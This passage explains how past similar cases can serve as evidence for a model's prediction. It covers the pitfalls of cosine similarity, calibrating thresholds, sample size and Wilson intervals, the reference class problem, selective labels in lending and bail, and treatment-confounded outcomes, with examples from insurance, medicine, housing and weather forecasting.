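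Cosine scores from learned representations have a deeper problem, which Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) demonstrated for a type of recommendation model in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* The model gives each user and item a list of numbers, and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose a user has the list (3, 1) and two items have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 4 for the first item and 2 for the second, and the cosine similarity of the items is 0.

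If we multiply the user's second number by ten and divide each item's second number by ten, the predictions are still 4 and 2, but the items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Rescaling the first numbers this way instead of the second gives a cosine of −0.98. The items can therefore count as nearly identical, unrelated or almost opposite while the model's predictions stay the same.

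Steck and colleagues showed that under one common way of training these models, all such versions are equally good solutions. In one extreme case, every pair of different items has a cosine of zero, which they call "quite a bizarre result". Another way of training gives unique cosines, but they consider it an open question whether those are the best measure of similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the point more generally: changing the coordinates of a representation can change the cosines without losing any information.

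Cosine search can still be useful. The numbers are fixed once training has finished, and the search may find good matches, although it separates look-alike species poorly in photographs of birds. But a score of 0.92 from one model can't be compared with 0.92 from another, or from the same model after retraining. Scores may not even be comparable within a model. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that in the language model BERT, cosine understates the similarity of common words relative to human judgement. A pair of common words could therefore have the same score as a pair of rare ones, even though people would consider the common pair more alike.

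### Calibrating a threshold

A developer can find out what the scores mean by checking them against cases with known outcomes. The insurer would set aside some past drivers before training the model or choosing a similarity measure. It would then compare each one with everyone in the library, recording the pair's score and whether the two drivers had the same outcome. Here is an invented result for 100,000 pairs, from a population in which 30 per cent of drivers have an accident.

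| Similarity score | Pairs | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 1,000 | 81% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 4,000 | 70% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 10,000 | 61% |
| Below 0.85 | 85,000 | 57% |

Two drivers picked at random would have the same outcome 58 per cent of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), so agreement near that level is not useful evidence of similarity. Pairs in the band that includes a score of 0.92 agree 70 per cent of the time, 12 points more than chance. If the insurer wants at least 80 per cent agreement, it has to set the threshold at 0.95, and it may then have no similar cases to show for many drivers.

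Each driver appears in many of the 100,000 pairs, and a hub could dominate a whole band, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The insurer should therefore judge the uncertainty by the number of drivers it set aside. It should also separately check the drivers who had accidents, because pairs easily agree when most drivers have had none. Given the findings on common and rare words, it would be sensible to repeat the check for different groups of drivers. After any retraining of the model, the insurer has to redo the calibration from the beginning.

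### Similar to the model or similar to people

A threshold calibrated on outcomes can still admit past cases that look nothing like the current one to the person reading the display. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with images. An accurate classifier can sort butterflies from moths using patterns that people don't notice, so the butterfly it treats as closest to a given photograph may look quite different to a person.

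They asked crowdworkers to look at a reference image and two others, and to pick the one that looked more like the reference. Each answer is a triplet, made up of a reference, a closer image and a farther one. They then trained a network on two goals at once. The first was the usual one of predicting the right class. For the second, each triplet added a penalty of

max( d(reference, closer) − d(reference, farther) + 1, 0 )

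where d is the distance between two images in the network's representation. The penalty disappears only when the closer image is nearer to the reference by at least one unit. Both goals had equal weight, and the result was a single representation that serves both to classify images and to retrieve them.

The butterfly experiment used 200 photographs and 4,000 triplets. A second experiment used 3,166 chest X-rays, with or without pneumonia, and 2,000 triplets. New participants with no medical training then classified images. For each image, they saw the nearest example from each class but not the model's prediction. The table gives the share of images they classified correctly.

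| How the program chose the examples | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, by an ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, by the network trained on triplets | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifiers were about 97 per cent accurate on their own, yet people did worse with the butterflies and moths they retrieved than with random ones. On the X-rays, the cases they retrieved were no better than random ones. A model can evidently be very good at a task and still be bad at choosing which past cases a person should look at.

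It is less clear why the triplets helped so much. When participants compared the examples directly, they judged the new network's choice more similar than the ordinary classifier's only 53 per cent of the time for butterflies and moths, and 52 per cent for X-rays, which was not a significant difference. But those comparisons covered only examples from the same class as the model's prediction. A participant who sees one image from each class also needs the image from the wrong class to look less similar, and that may explain much of the improvement.

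The researchers also ran simulations with two fictional insect species that differ in head and body size but not in tail length or texture. When a simulated judge compared insects only by tail and texture, training on its triplets barely raised the judge's accuracy, from 75.3 per cent with the ordinary classifier to 75.9 per cent. For a judge whose sense of similarity was enough to classify 92 per cent of the insects, accuracy rose from 89.7 to 94.9 per cent. Matching the examples to human perception therefore seems to help only if people already perceive something relevant, which is a reason to collect triplets for X-rays from radiologists.

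Liu and colleagues warn against keeping an accurate classifier unchanged and using a second network, trained only to imitate human judgements of similarity, to choose the examples. The examples would look convincing whatever the classifier had based its prediction on, and the explanation "becomes persuasion rather than justification". They therefore trained one representation for both classifying and choosing examples. The warning applies when the examples are offered as an explanation of the prediction. A hospital could still use a separate search to find similar-looking X-rays, as long as it presented them as extra evidence and not as the model's reasons.

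The researchers also tested a deliberately one-sided display, which paired the nearest example from the predicted class with the farthest from the other. Accuracy with the new network rose to 97.8 per cent for butterflies and moths and 90.0 per cent for X-rays. They don't recommend this display, because it pushes people towards the model's answer and would probably lead to over-reliance. Higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that the retrieved cases were selected fairly, particularly when the model is usually right.

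### Adjusting for the differences that remain

Sometimes the library has no close match. House valuers constantly have this problem, so they adjust the prices of comparable houses. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) do the same with a model's help in *Comparables XAI*. Their program starts from a past case and changes its features step by step until they match the present case. The model's predictions at each step determine how much that step adds or subtracts.

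In one example, the house being valued has 910 square feet of living area. The first comparable house sold for $600,000 and needs three adjustments.

| Change to the comparable house | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

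A second house sold for $710,000, and similar adjustments reduce that price to $662,300. The program then averages the two adjusted prices, giving the first a weight of 46 per cent and the second 54 per cent because the second house is slightly more similar, and gets $620,200. Without the adjustments, the same average would have been $659,400. (The figures are rounded.)

Writing the steps out lets the reader question them. Moving a house 0.05 miles (less than 100 metres) closer to downtown supposedly adds almost $45,000, and a valuer would want to know why. The adjusted price is also higher than the model's own prediction, which was $504,600. The model had also undervalued both comparable houses. The method starts from real sale prices and uses the model only to estimate the effect of differences between the houses, so part of the model's error cancels out.

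A simpler version would use one fixed rate per square foot, but such rates become unreliable when the houses are very different and prices don't rise in a straight line. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a chain of short straight segments, which they call a trace, to the model's predictions between the two houses. They train it to follow the model closely, with penalties for changing many features at once, changing the same feature twice, reversing direction or taking very uneven steps. Most of these penalties make the trace easier to read but somewhat less accurate.

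In a test of the method, 330 people recruited online estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four displays: comparable cases alone, cases with a linear regression, cases with linear adjustments, or cases with traces. The number of cases varied from one to four. For each estimate, participants gave a range they were 90 per cent confident contained the true value. Those shown traces made smaller errors than those shown any other display, and gave narrower ranges. Linear adjustments were not significantly better than unadjusted cases, so the gain from traces seems to depend on following the curve of the model's predictions.

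Participants made smaller errors with two cases than with one. A third case changed little, and errors rose with a fourth. Participants' ranges also narrowed from one case to two but no further. Each additional case is usually less similar than the last and adds another column of figures to read. In an earlier round with 25 students, several found the traces overwhelming, and one said they felt too lazy to open them once there were three or four cases.

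Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals, who liked having one change per step because it matched their own practice. One objected that each step relies on in-between houses that have never been sold and so have no market price. Another took a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable house was not similar enough. The method doesn't determine whether the comparables are similar enough, because it assumes that someone has already chosen them.

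Adjustment works well for prices and salaries, which can change by any amount. Sarah's case is harder, because Claire either had an accident or she didn't. For such outcomes, Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the model's probabilities. The insurer could then tell Sarah how much lower the model's estimate of Claire's risk would be if Claire drove as Sarah does, but no adjustment can show whether Claire would still have had the accident.

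## What does "six of ten similar cases" say about the present one?

Iliana's display shows that six of ten people in similar past cases reoffended, and adds "(60%)". That figure is a neighbour frequency, the share of those ten people who reoffended. A reader could easily mistake it for Iliana's own chance of reoffending, the model's accuracy on people like her, or the model's confidence in its prediction.

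### Four numbers that look alike

The same confusion can arise with Sarah. Her five nearest drivers by weighted distance were B, Claire, G, H and J, and the insurer's model predicted that she would have no accident. The table shows what the model would have predicted for each of the five and what happened to them.

| Past driver | Model's score | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver B | 11.0 | no accident | no accident |
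| Claire | 13.5 | accident | accident |
| Driver G | 13.5 | accident | no accident |
| Driver H | 10.2 | no accident | no accident |
| Driver J | 9.5 | no accident | accident |

Three of the five (B, G and H) had no accident, so the neighbour frequency of the predicted outcome is 60 per cent. The model was right about a different three (B, Claire and H), so its accuracy on the neighbours is also 60 per cent. If the insurer turns scores into accident probabilities with the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(12.5 − score)), Sarah's score of 12 gives 38 per cent. The model's stated confidence that she won't have an accident is therefore 62 per cent, though the true probability could be 90 per cent.

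These numbers can change independently. If driver G had had an accident, the neighbour frequency would fall to 40 per cent and the accuracy would rise to 80 per cent. Doubling the exponent in the formula would raise the model's stated confidence to 73 per cent without changing any prediction or neighbour.

The ten people matched Iliana on every feature, so the model must have made the same prediction for all of them. If it predicted that she would reoffend, it was right about exactly the six who did, so its accuracy on the ten equals the share who reoffended. But if the model learned from those cases, its accuracy on them can overstate how well it predicts new ones.

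Hüllermeier suggests that a mixed set of neighbours makes a prediction look uncertain, and a uniform set makes it more trustworthy. This is a sensible way to judge uncertainty about the outcome, but it doesn't show how precisely we know the risk. If 500 of 1,000 neighbours had an accident, either outcome is about equally likely, but we know the risk quite precisely. With five accidents among five neighbours, the outcome looks certain, yet the true risk could be below 60 per cent.

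### Weighting the cases

A plain count treats Claire and a driver twice as far from Sarah as equally good evidence. The similarity-weighted frequency gives closer cases more say:

p̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of past case i, based on its similarity to the present case, and yᵢ is 1 if that case had the outcome and 0 if it didn't. Suppose five cases have weights of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and last had the outcome. The weighted frequency is 1.1/2.0, or 55 per cent, while the plain frequency is 40 per cent.

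In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that averages of this kind approach the true probability as the library grows, whatever the distribution of the cases, if the weights meet three conditions. The total weight on cases beyond any fixed distance from the present one must shrink to zero, and the largest weight on any single case must also shrink to zero. A third, technical condition limits how much the weighting can inflate an average.

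For the k nearest neighbours, it is enough that k grows with the library while becoming an ever smaller share of it. An insurer could use 100 neighbours from a library of 10,000 cases and 1,000 from a library of a million. Using more neighbours reduces the effect of chance, and drawing them from a smaller share of the library keeps them similar to the present case.

A single neighbour can never satisfy this, because its frequency is always 0 or 100 per cent. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) gives the resulting error rate. If every driver has a 30 per cent risk, the best possible rule predicts no accident for everyone and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Copying the nearest driver's outcome is wrong 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), however large the library is.

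Stone's result concerns the probability given the recorded features. If the insurer doesn't record drinking, the estimate will approach the average risk of everyone whose recorded features match Sarah's, whether or not they drink. The result also assumes that the library is a fair sample of the population she belongs to, and it doesn't establish how many cases are enough.

### The axioms behind the formula

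Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, approached the formula from another direction. They asked what rules a sensible person would follow when turning a library into probabilities, and proposed two. The invariance axiom requires that the order of the cases makes no difference. (If recent cases matter more, the date should be one of the features.) The concatenation axiom deals with merging two libraries, D and E:

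p(D and E together) = λ p(D) + (1 − λ) p(E), for some λ between 0 and 1

Suppose a doctor is considering a treatment after which patients improve, stay the same or get worse. She estimates the probabilities of these outcomes for her patient as 60, 30 and 10 per cent from one hospital's records, and as 20, 30 and 50 per cent from another's. If she merges the records, her new estimate must be a weighted average of the two. If the first hospital's patients have a total similarity weight of 6 and the second's have a total of 2, the weight on the first estimate, λ, is 6/8, and the merged probabilities are 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

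Billot and colleagues proved that anyone who follows both axioms must take a similarity-weighted average of the probabilities that each case suggests on its own. This reduces to the formula above under two more assumptions: an outcome that never occurs in the library gets a probability of zero, and swapping the names of two outcomes just swaps their probabilities. The proof needs at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't cover Sarah's yes-or-no question, for which two of the four researchers and a colleague provided separate axioms. Wang's (2019) comment on the original, *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, extended the theorem to situations where several cases suggest the same probabilities.

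The k-nearest rule violates the concatenation axiom. Suppose two clinics each look at their three nearest patients. At one clinic, the patient at distance 1 had the outcome and those at distances 2 and 3 didn't. At the other, the patient at 1.1 had it and those at 2.1 and 3.1 didn't. Each clinic reports one in three. When they merge their records, the three nearest patients are at 1, 1.1 and 2, and the answer becomes two in three. The merged answer is arguably better because it uses closer patients, which is a reason to doubt the axiom as a general rule. A fixed similarity threshold never has this effect, because whether a patient counts doesn't depend on who else is in the library.

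Billot and colleagues themselves give two kinds of exception. One is reasoning about an underlying cause, such as the bias of a coin. A record of 100 heads suggests that the next two tosses will both be heads, and a record of 100 tails suggests that both will be tails. On either record alone, one head and one tail has little chance. Together the records suggest a fair coin, for which that result has a probability of one half, far outside the range between the two separate estimates.

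The other exception is when the similarity function is learned from the cases, as in many systems that take their weights from a trained model. The axioms don't specify a similarity function, and Billot and colleagues consider the choice an empirical question. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) proposes estimating the function from data and calls the resulting frequencies objective probabilities.

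The axioms are also hard to reconcile with Stone's conditions. They give each case a fixed weight above zero, so distant drivers keep their share of the total weight however large the library grows. The estimate then approaches an average over near and distant drivers, which may differ from Sarah's risk. To get closer to her risk, the insurer would have to reduce the weights of distant drivers as the library grew, which the axioms don't allow.

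### How much ten cases can tell

Even if all ten cases are perfect matches, ten is a small number. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the textbook formula, is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Over many samples, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time.

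| Count | Frequency | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |

Iliana's "60%" is therefore compatible with a risk of one in three or four in five. A count of zero is even easier to misread. If the true risk of a complication were 25 per cent, ten patients in a row would still avoid one about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰), so "none of the ten similar patients had a complication" doesn't rule out a risk above one in four.

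Billot and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is unreasonable for very small libraries, since a single past case gives its outcome a probability of 100 per cent. A common remedy is to add imaginary cases that match the general rate. If 30 per cent of all drivers have an accident, the insurer might add ten cases, three of them with accidents. Six of ten then becomes nine of 20, or 45 per cent, and zero of ten becomes three of 20, or 15 per cent. The choice of ten is arbitrary, but it matters less as real cases accumulate.

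Weighting reduces the amount of evidence further, because a few cases do most of the work. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = ( Σᵢ wᵢ )² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the five cases with weights of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective number of cases is 2.0²/1.12, or about 3.6. Putting 3.6 cases and the weighted frequency of 55 per cent into Wilson's formula gives a rough interval of 17 to 88 per cent. Describing the evidence as "based on five similar cases" overstates it by more than a third.

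Cases that share a cause also provide less evidence, such as ten accidents or lucky escapes from the same town in the same icy winter. If the outcomes of n cases have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the cases provide as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.2 are again equivalent to about 3.6 independent cases.

### Near cases or many cases

The insurer can get more cases by accepting less similar ones. Suppose Sarah's true risk is 30 per cent, and that risk rises as drivers become less like her. The insurer can choose among three similarity thresholds, each twice as wide as the one before. Bias is the gap between the average risk of the drivers within the threshold and Sarah's own risk. Spread is the standard deviation of the observed frequency due to chance. The typical error is the square root of bias squared plus spread squared.

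| Distance threshold | Drivers | Their average risk | Bias | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 31% | 1 point | 15 points | 15 points |
| 1 | 40 | 34% | 4 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| 2 | 160 | 46% | 16 points | 4 points | 16 points |

The middle threshold is the best of the three. The widest is hardly worse than the narrowest on average, but it is more misleading. With 160 drivers and a frequency of 46 per cent, its confidence interval runs from 38 to 54 per cent, which excludes the true risk of 30 per cent. The interval reflects only sampling error, so it narrows as the insurer adds more drivers, even dissimilar ones.

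How quickly neighbours become less similar depends on the number of dimensions in which cases really vary. For weather records, Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021) worked out in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* that the typical distance to the k-th nearest case is roughly proportional to (k/L)^(1/d), where L is the size of the library and d is the number of dimensions. Going from the 10th neighbour to the 40th doubles the distance in two dimensions but adds only 15 per cent in ten. The increase is smaller in ten dimensions because the nearest neighbours are already far away.

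### Choosing k after seeing the outcomes

Someone who already knows the outcomes can pick the number of neighbours that supports the conclusion they want. Here are seven past cases in order of similarity.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of this case | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Share of "yes" so far | 100% | 100% | 67% | 75% | 60% | 50% | 43% |

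Suppose the outcome was "yes" in both of the two most similar cases, three of the four most similar, and three of the seven most similar. All three counts are true, so a developer can support a prediction of "yes" by stopping at two or four cases, or a prediction of "no" by going on to seven.

Suppose each outcome is a coin toss. If k is fixed at seven, the chance that at least 75 per cent of the cases are "yes" is only 6 per cent. If the developer can choose any k from two to seven after seeing the outcomes, the chance of finding such a majority rises to 38 per cent. A developer who would accept a 75 per cent majority in either direction can find one three times out of four. A confidence interval doesn't account for this choice, because it assumes that k was fixed in advance.

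Changing the threshold, the features or the similarity measure after seeing the outcomes has the same effect. The insurer can avoid the problem by using other drivers' records to choose these settings and k. For example, it can hide the outcomes of some past customers and check which k predicts them best. It should then use that k for Sarah, whatever her neighbours did.

### A girl with lupus

*Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) describes a case in which doctors at Stanford's children's hospital faced most of these problems at once. Their patient was a 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. She also had heavy protein loss through the kidneys, an inflamed pancreas and antibodies associated with clotting. The doctors feared a blood clot, but the drugs that prevent clots can cause dangerous bleeding.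 They found no relevant studies, and their colleagues couldn't agree.

One of the doctors therefore spent less than four hours searching the hospital's electronic records of 98 children with lupus. The table gives the counts and published relative risks, with Wilson intervals added for the frequencies.

| Children with lupus | Had a clot | Frequency (95% interval) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
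|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 of 98 | 10% (6% to 18%) | – |
| Heavy protein loss at any time | 8 of 36 | 22% (12% to 38%) | 7.8 (1.7 to 50) |
| Heavy protein loss for over 60 days | 7 of 23 | 30% (16% to 51%) | 14.7 (3.3 to 96) |
| Inflamed pancreas | 5 of 8 | 63% (31% to 86%) | 11.8 (3.8 to 27) |
| Clotting-related antibodies | 6 of 51 | 12% (6% to 23%) | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

The girl's risk was 10 per cent if we count her as a child with lupus, 12 per cent as one with the antibodies and 63 per cent as one with an inflamed pancreas. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine which group gives a person's probability. A narrow group may have too few people to give a reliable frequency, even though the narrowest one is the natural choice. Only eight of the 98 children had an inflamed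 pancreas, so at most eight can have shared all three of her complications, and the article gives no count for that group.

Billot and colleagues start from the same difficulty, that a physician may have few or no past patients who exactly match the present one. Their weighted average lets her also use patients who match less closely, but it turns the reference class problem into one of choosing weights, because she still has to decide how much an inflamed pancreas should count compared with the antibodies.

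The figures for the pancreas are stronger than you would expect from a count of eight. Even the low end of the interval, 31 per cent, is well above the 18 per cent at the top of the range for all 98 children, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The relative risks are less certain, because an interval from 3.3 to 96 is consistent with anything from a moderate increase in risk to a very large one. Comparing the 23 children who had prolonged protein loss with the other 75, three of whom had clots, gives a ratio of 7.6 rather than the published 14.7, which presumably uses a narrower comparison group.

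These counts measure only how often clots occurred, but the decision also depended on how many clots an anticoagulant would prevent and how many bleeds it would cause. The doctors gave the girl anticoagulants within 24 hours of her admission. She had no clot and no lasting harm from the treatment, but Frankovich and colleagues admit that "we may never really know" whether they were right.

The hospital did not repeat the experiment. Standen (2015) reported for NPR that it had decided its systems weren't ready. The doctor might have used the wrong search terms, the search engine might have had bugs, or someone might have copied the records incorrectly. Frankovich agreed that repeating the experiment was too risky.

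### From one search to a consultation service

Longhurst and two other colleagues proposed making such searches routine, in *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (2014). Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019), in *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, argued for a specialist service in which medical and data experts would do the searching. Stanford ran such a service from 2017 to 2019, and Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) reported on its first 100 requests in *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service*.

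A doctor emailed a question, and a clinician on the team helped define the patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and period. The team then searched the records of 3.1 million Stanford patients or two much larger collections of insurance claims. If a definition matched very few patients, the clinician said so in the first conversation so the doctor could loosen it. A looser definition gives more cases but less similar ones. This was a reasonable way to make that trade-off because the doctor changed the definition before seeing the report on the outcomes.

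The team completed 83 of the 100 requests, typically in five days and at an estimated cost of $550 each. Some of the others failed because too few patients matched. Of the completed reports, 48 described what had happened to similar patients and 35 compared treatments. For the comparisons, the team matched patients who had received different treatments but were otherwise alike. The search for the girl with lupus had not included this step.

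Callahan and colleagues also tested the method on pairs of drugs and outcomes that earlier projects had listed as unrelated. It wrongly found an effect in 27 of 137 pairs from one list (20 per cent) and 7 of 42 from another (17 per cent). At the significance level they used, chance alone should have produced errors in about 5 per cent of pairs. The matching probably left differences between the patients that also affected their outcomes. Small samples are not the main explanation, because each test required at least 100 patients who had taken the drug.

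When the team repeated its comparisons in a different database, the results agreed for 68 per cent of outcomes in one set of claims data and 74 per cent in the other. Both figures are within the range of 67 to 87 per cent that Callahan and colleagues give for agreement between randomised trials. Still, a doctor would have received a different answer from another database for more than a quarter of the outcomes.

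Ten of the 83 reports changed patient care, 52 guided further research and 27 led to no clear action. One report, for a child with a rare nerve disorder, summarised 118 patients of similar age. Together with further tests, it suggested that the symptoms followed a viral infection, and the child improved on steroids. The study didn't measure whether the service generally improved patients' outcomes, which Callahan and colleagues say still needs to be studied.

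Members of the team founded a company, Atropos Health, to offer the idea nationally, according to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*. In June 2025 Atropos Health reported that Stanford was bringing this kind of evidence into physicians' workflow and clinical notes. According to Pennic's *Atropos Health Launches Alexandria* (2026), the company's library holds more than 33 million findings, with two billion planned by the end of 2026. The reliability of each finding depends on how many patients it is based on and how well they match, not on the size of the library.

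### Waiting for the same weather

Weather forecasters have long looked for similar past cases, which they call analogues. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere, with about 1,000 grid points at three pressure levels. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones" (quoted in Platzer et al.).

In 1994 Huug van den Dool calculated how long one would have to wait for a good one. Suppose that two random days match on any one independent aspect of the weather with probability α. If there are D such aspects, they match on all of them with probability α^D. The chance that none of L past days matches today is then (1 − α^D)^L, and keeping this below 5 per cent requires

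L > ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α^D) ≈ 3/α^D

If α is one in ten, a forecaster needs about 300 past days to find a match on two aspects, 300,000 for five and 30 billion for ten. Thirty billion days is about 82 million years, and the record would have to be even longer because consecutive days are not independent. Van den Dool estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two weather patterns that match across the whole Northern Hemisphere to within observational error, compared with about 10¹⁰ years for the age of the universe.

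Forecasters can find good matches sooner by comparing a smaller area or fewer dimensions. Within a circle of about 900 kilometres' radius, a few decades of records usually contain several good matches, which are useful for forecasts 12 hours ahead. Platzer and colleagues report that modern methods first reduce the number of dimensions and then use a few dozen matches instead of one. A doctor who matches patients on three features instead of thirty also finds matches more easily, but may be leaving out a feature that matters.

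When the record is short, the few similar past cases may give little guidance. In 2014, forecasters wanted to know whether El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would develop that winter. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), an article on a US government climate site, picked the six years since 1950 in which sea temperatures had behaved most like those of the previous 13 months. Three of the six led to an El Niño and three didn't. The Wilson interval for three of six is 19 to 81 per cent, which is too wide to help a forecaster much. The article adds that the six years gave a somewhat narrower range of temperatures than randomly chosen years would have, but a wider one than the best forecasting models.

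When no analogue existed, Van den Dool's remedy was to construct one. The NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* combines past patterns of sea temperature so that the mixture is as close to the present pattern as desired. It gives some past years negative weights, which means it subtracts their patterns. The result can be a better forecast than any single year would give, but it is no longer a frequency, and a year with a negative weight would be hard to present as a similar case.

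## How can the choice of past cases bias the evidence?

A confidence interval accounts for the small number of cases, but it assumes that those cases are a fair sample. Often they aren't, because the library lacks some outcomes or contains too many of others, or because the search favours cases that agree with the prediction. Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't remove this bias.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

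A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its library of loans with known outcomes contains only people it accepted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this situation, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will miss the hearing only if a judge releases them.

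*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reports that a German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 (4.2 per cent) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 per cent, if none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 61 per cent, if all of them would have. It is probably above 4.2 per cent, because the bank used a scorecard to refuse the applicants it thought most likely to default. Banks can estimate the missing outcomes with methods known as reject inference, but the paper concludes that this bank's data can't determine the correction.

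A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and this gap matters most for applicants who look risky. Suppose 100 past applicants closely resemble the present one, and the bank refused 60 of them. It may have accepted the other 40 for reasons that aren't in its records, such as a good impression at the interview. If four of the 40 defaulted, the display shows a neighbour frequency of 10 per cent, but the rate among all 100 could be from 4 to 64 per cent, depending on how many of the 60 would have defaulted.

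Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how much the refused applicants differ from the accepted ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits the difference with a number Γ. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the odds of the outcome in the hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in the observed cases. The accepted applicants' odds of default are 4 to 36, or 1 to 9. With Γ = 3, the refused applicants' odds are between 1 to 27 and 1 to 3, so between 3.6 and 25 per cent of them would have defaulted. The default rate among all 100 applicants is then between 6 and 19 per cent.

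Γ has to come from knowledge of lending or from outcomes collected separately. More records of accepted loans wouldn't narrow the range. The gap can also be much larger than in this example. Mansouri's data from LendingClub, a US online lender, contain 53,367 loans with outcomes from 2012 and 337,277 rejected applications with no outcomes.

Sometimes the missing outcomes exist elsewhere, for example when a hospital's patients have gone to another hospital for later care. Mansouri tested which ones are worth recovering by taking loans with known repayments and hiding their outcomes. Recovering about 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how informative they could be, removed a median of 61 per cent of the ambiguity about a model's largest errors. Recovering the same number at random removed 16 per cent.

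Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter one released 70 of 100 similar defendants, and ten of those 70 missed their hearing. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 people the model rates as riskiest. If fewer than ten of the remaining 70 missed their hearing, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This method, called contraction, needs no guesses about people in jail, because the lenient judge released everyone in the comparison. It is a way to evaluate models, not to fill gaps in a library, but a court could apply the same idea by taking similar cases from its most lenient judges, whose files have the fewest missing outcomes.

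*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes in the training data where experts consistently make the same decision. This may help a model learn what the experts know. But the filled-in cases don't belong in a display of past outcomes, because nobody observed their outcomes. If the experts share a prejudice, the display would also present it as a fact about similar people.

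Testing the display on past loans won't expose the problem, because the test cases have the same gap. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a lending model's accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

### Outcomes that treatment changed

Some recorded outcomes reflect what someone did to prevent a worse one. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked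 so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team considered them too risky to use because it couldn't see what other such patterns they had learned. It chose logistic regression, where correcting the weight for asthma was easy. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of model on 14,199 patients from the project, and it again associated asthma with lower risk. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

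A doctor might send a patient with asthma home because 19 of the 20 most similar past patients survived, even though all 20 had been in intensive care. A case library has no weight for asthma that someone could correct. Leaving asthma out of the similarity measure wouldn't solve the problem either, because the search would then match the patient mostly with people without asthma, who are at less risk than she would be at home.

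The display should therefore show each patient's treatment next to the outcome. If the hospital has never sent a patient like her home, the library contains no direct evidence about that choice, however many cases it holds. The count of 19 in 20 is still a reasonable estimate of how she will do if she gets the usual care, which may be what her family wants to know.

### Duplicates and old cases

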